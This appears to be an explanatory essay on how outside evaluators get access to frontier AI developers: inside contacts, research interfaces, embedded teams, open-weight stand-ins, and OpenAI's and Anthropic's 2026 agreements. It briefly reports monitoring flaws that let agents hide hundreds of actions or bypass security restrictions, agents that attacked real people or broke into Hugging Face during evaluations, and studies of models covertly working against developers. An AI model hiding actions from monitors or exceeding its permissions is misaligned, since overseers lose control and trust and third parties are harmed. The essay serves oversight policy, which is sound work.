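Outsiders depend less on an inside contact's word if they can examine the system themselves, but they rarely get everything an employee has. Some safety researchers use the term **partial insiders** for people who have part of an employee's access without having the job. An employee may differ from an outsider in several ways:

- They can reach the model's weights and checkpoints, the training data, the code, test results and incident reports.
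- They have computing power, high request limits, internal research tools and the company's best AI agents to help with their work.
- They know how the company trains its models, what it will train next and when it plans to release it.
- They can talk to the leadership, argue for delaying a release and sometimes change the code.
- They are less free to criticise the company, because they may own shares in it and have friends there.

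A company can grant most of these separately. For example, an evaluator might read every incident report but have no say in a release. A promise of "employee-like access" is therefore vague until the company says which parts of an employee's access are included.

### Four arrangements compared

Besides working through a contact, testers can use a research interface (an API with functions that ordinary customers don't get), embed with the developer, or test an open-weight model as a stand-in for the closed one. Nobody seems to have measured these four arrangements against each other, so the entries below are judgements.

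| | Inside contact | Research interface | Embedded evaluator | Open-weight stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can test | Anything the contact can run or look up, if they know to ask | The model and its filters, using whatever functions the developer adds | Potentially also training, internal use and company procedures | Attack methods and white-box tools, but not the closed model or its safeguards |
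| Security risk | Low, since sensitive material stays with an employee | Moderate, since someone could misuse an unprotected version | High, since evaluators learn trade secrets | None to the developer's secrets, though attacks may carry over |
| Cost to the developer | A large part of one employee's week | High to set up, low for each extra tester | Equipment, office space, supervision and legal work for each team | None |
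| Independence of the tester | Weak, since an employee produces the results | Moderate, since testers run their own tests but can lose access | Potentially strong, depending on scope and publication rights | Complete |
| Testers it can serve | A few teams per contact | Probably dozens | A handful of people | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The ECB estimates that a red team's attack on a bank takes up 10 to 30 hours of the control team lead's week. If each red team needed that much of an inside contact's time, one full-time employee could serve roughly one to four teams.

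A research interface removes much of this bottleneck because testers send their own messages. OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the version without guardrails, the model's full reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software for outside assessments. The guide matters because a badly configured agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

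Testers who use unprotected versions also need a safe place to run them. In the hacking evaluation that led to attacks on real people, the UK institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access and had OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI describes a second incident, in which the security testing firm Irregular meant to keep its tests off the internet but set them up wrongly. Running tests in-house doesn't guarantee safety either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own exercises.

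Embedded evaluators can examine things that an interface for querying a model wouldn't include. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study its monitoring system. The researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that, besides the way for agents to hide hundreds of actions, they found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems, and METR says this uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

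The companies' main worry about embedding is that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Evaluators take precautions too. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only certain METR staff may see. This should reduce accidental leaks, but an evaluator who learns a useful training method can still take that knowledge to a new job.

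Embedded evaluators may also get more time, and some embedded teams now stay for months. By contrast, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight days to test two early versions of GPT-5.5, and that METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those tests were short mainly because the developers shared the models shortly before release. A developer could offer a research interface for months as well.

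Testers can look at an open-weight model's activations, fine-tune it and publish everything without anyone's permission, which is why so many of the experiments on auditing and defensive training used open models. But it is hard to know whether the results apply to a closed model. Testers have found a real flaw if an attack works on the open model and then on the closed product. When it works only on the open model, the closed one might have better refusal training, or a filter might have stopped its answer.

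This makes a stand-in more useful for preparing a test than for replacing one. A red team could try 1,000 attacks on an open model, then ask the contact to run the 50 most promising on the closed model. It should also include some that failed on the open model, because those can still work on the closed one.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. In its post, as IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it, OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The details differ a good deal between the four, as the longer quotations collected by Mowshowitz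 show:

| Organisation | What it assesses | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, behaviour they flagged, and some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records |
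| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without much further detail |

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. A single attempt would disprove the third claim. But Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA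 intentan* (2026). It could therefore confirm the claim for those periods without ruling out an attempt at another time.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

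Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to add about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions. That may be the more valuable part, because even an excellent safety test doesn't protect anyone if the company ignores the result.

The publication terms vary too. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. What METR may publish is less clear.

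Goodfire will help OpenAI improve the models it studies, so its job looks more like blue team work than independent assessment. Mowshowitz says the job "seems a lot like" contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Close cooperation can be useful in a purple team, but readers shouldn't treat Goodfire's findings as an independent assessment of OpenAI.

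### How far "embedded" falls short of employee access

The most serious limits are on talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

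This gives Apollo about the same access to what staff know as a red team with several inside contacts. Apollo can compare employees' accounts, but OpenAI chooses the employees. An employee with an awkward concern may well not raise it if the company must be told about the conversation beforehand. Apollo has other evidence, such as code and monitoring records, but staff often know which records are worth reading.

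OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims. Both sides could be right, because training data and checkpoints from an unreleased model are far more than most outsiders get but much less than an employee can usually see.

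Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the outside teams. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it judges the agreements by a sensible standard that METR had proposed in October, under which evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". A company could meet that standard without showing its evaluators everything. For instance, a safety researcher doesn't normally need customers' payment details, but does need to ask colleagues questions.

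Shortly after leaving OpenAI, safety researcher Mikita Balesni wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access that week, although Altman had already made his promise. Balesni and the two other employees OpenAI dismissed in the dispute over information-sharing regard the agreements as a retreat. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the assessments. He points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

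### What Anthropic has done since September

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the original promise. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

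METR and Anthropic's staff can share other information much as colleagues would. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that employees can talk to the METR team as they would to someone working on alignment risk. This may be the biggest practical difference from Apollo's terms at OpenAI, because METR can learn about problems that nobody selected for it.

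Anthropic withholds the architecture from its evaluators because they may also work with other companies, though it says it can share such details after an internal review when they matter enough. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les*. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it hard for the team to ask most of its colleagues to check its reasoning.

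Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. This arrangement is the top tier of a system with three:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
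| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same rights as the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and has started talks with Hugging Face. A company that wants to work with many evaluators probably needs several tiers, because it can't give every evaluator a desk and a laptop. Tiers also let an evaluator show that it can protect secrets before it gets more of them.

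The embedded METR team doesn't seem to have published a report yet. On 5 November, METR published findings on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, but that project had begun well before Anthropic's September commitment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026).

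The November report still shows what direct access can achieve. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An inside contact might not have volunteered that, and outsiders who had seen only the public report would have had little reason to ask.

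Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR says the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for removing the details of training methods. But because of the redactions, direct access still leaves most readers having to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

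### Who decides on access

Developers still make most of these decisions. They choose the evaluators, negotiate the scope and can refuse to renew an agreement. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect. For example, a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

Political pressure has made developers more willing to let evaluators in. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and committed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that gave its evaluators poor access would risk criticism but not a legal penalty.

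The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test these models. They can skip the independent evaluation if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

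Signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code allows them to provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so a research interface can be enough. The code doesn't require a company to embed anyone. This commitment would give a red team a much stronger case for requesting a helpful-only model, though the developer still chooses among the applicants.

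Governments can also restrict access. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The request covered models that the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026), which relies on a Politico report. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report to Kelly by publication.

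The request, as described, was for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay of a few weeks can have the same effect on a test meant to inform a release. The UK institute's choice of a contact, a research interface or an embedded team would also have made little difference, because all three need the developer's cooperation. The institute could still test the public product after release, with the same limits as any outsider.

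### When a contact is enough

A contact is usually enough when the testers have a precise question and can check part of the answer. They might ask how many harmful answers the filter stopped in a run of 200 prompts, then compare the reported rate with their own results on the public product. The question should also require little judgement from the contact. Counting blocked answers from a log leaves less room for error than deciding which of 10,000 conversations look suspicious.

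The choice also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Asking a contact takes little effort and is reasonably safe if an error would only waste a week of the red team's time. But outsiders should produce the key result themselves if it will decide whether a company releases a dangerous model.

Verifying a developer's claim often doesn't require an embedded evaluator. OpenAI said that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The UK institute couldn't verify this, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. A contact's assurance wouldn't have solved this problem, but a few days with the final version through a research interface might have, because the institute already had the skills and a working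 attack.

A research interface is also better when evaluators need to revise an attack after each reply or run it many times. Embedding evaluators in the company makes sense when they don't yet know which questions to ask, or when the question concerns the company's conduct as well as its model. To learn whether employees act on safety warnings, for instance, evaluators need to read incident records and talk to people the company didn't choose. An open-weight model is the obvious place to start testing a new white-box method, and may be the only option available to most researchers.

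The two sides can write these conditions into the rules of engagement. Testers would begin with a contact, and the two sides might agree to give them direct access if the contact takes more than five working days to answer, if hidden test items go missing, or if the reported results don't match the public product. The developer would then have to provide direct access, which is more expensive, only when working through the contact had failed, and the testers wouldn't have to negotiate for it during a dispute.
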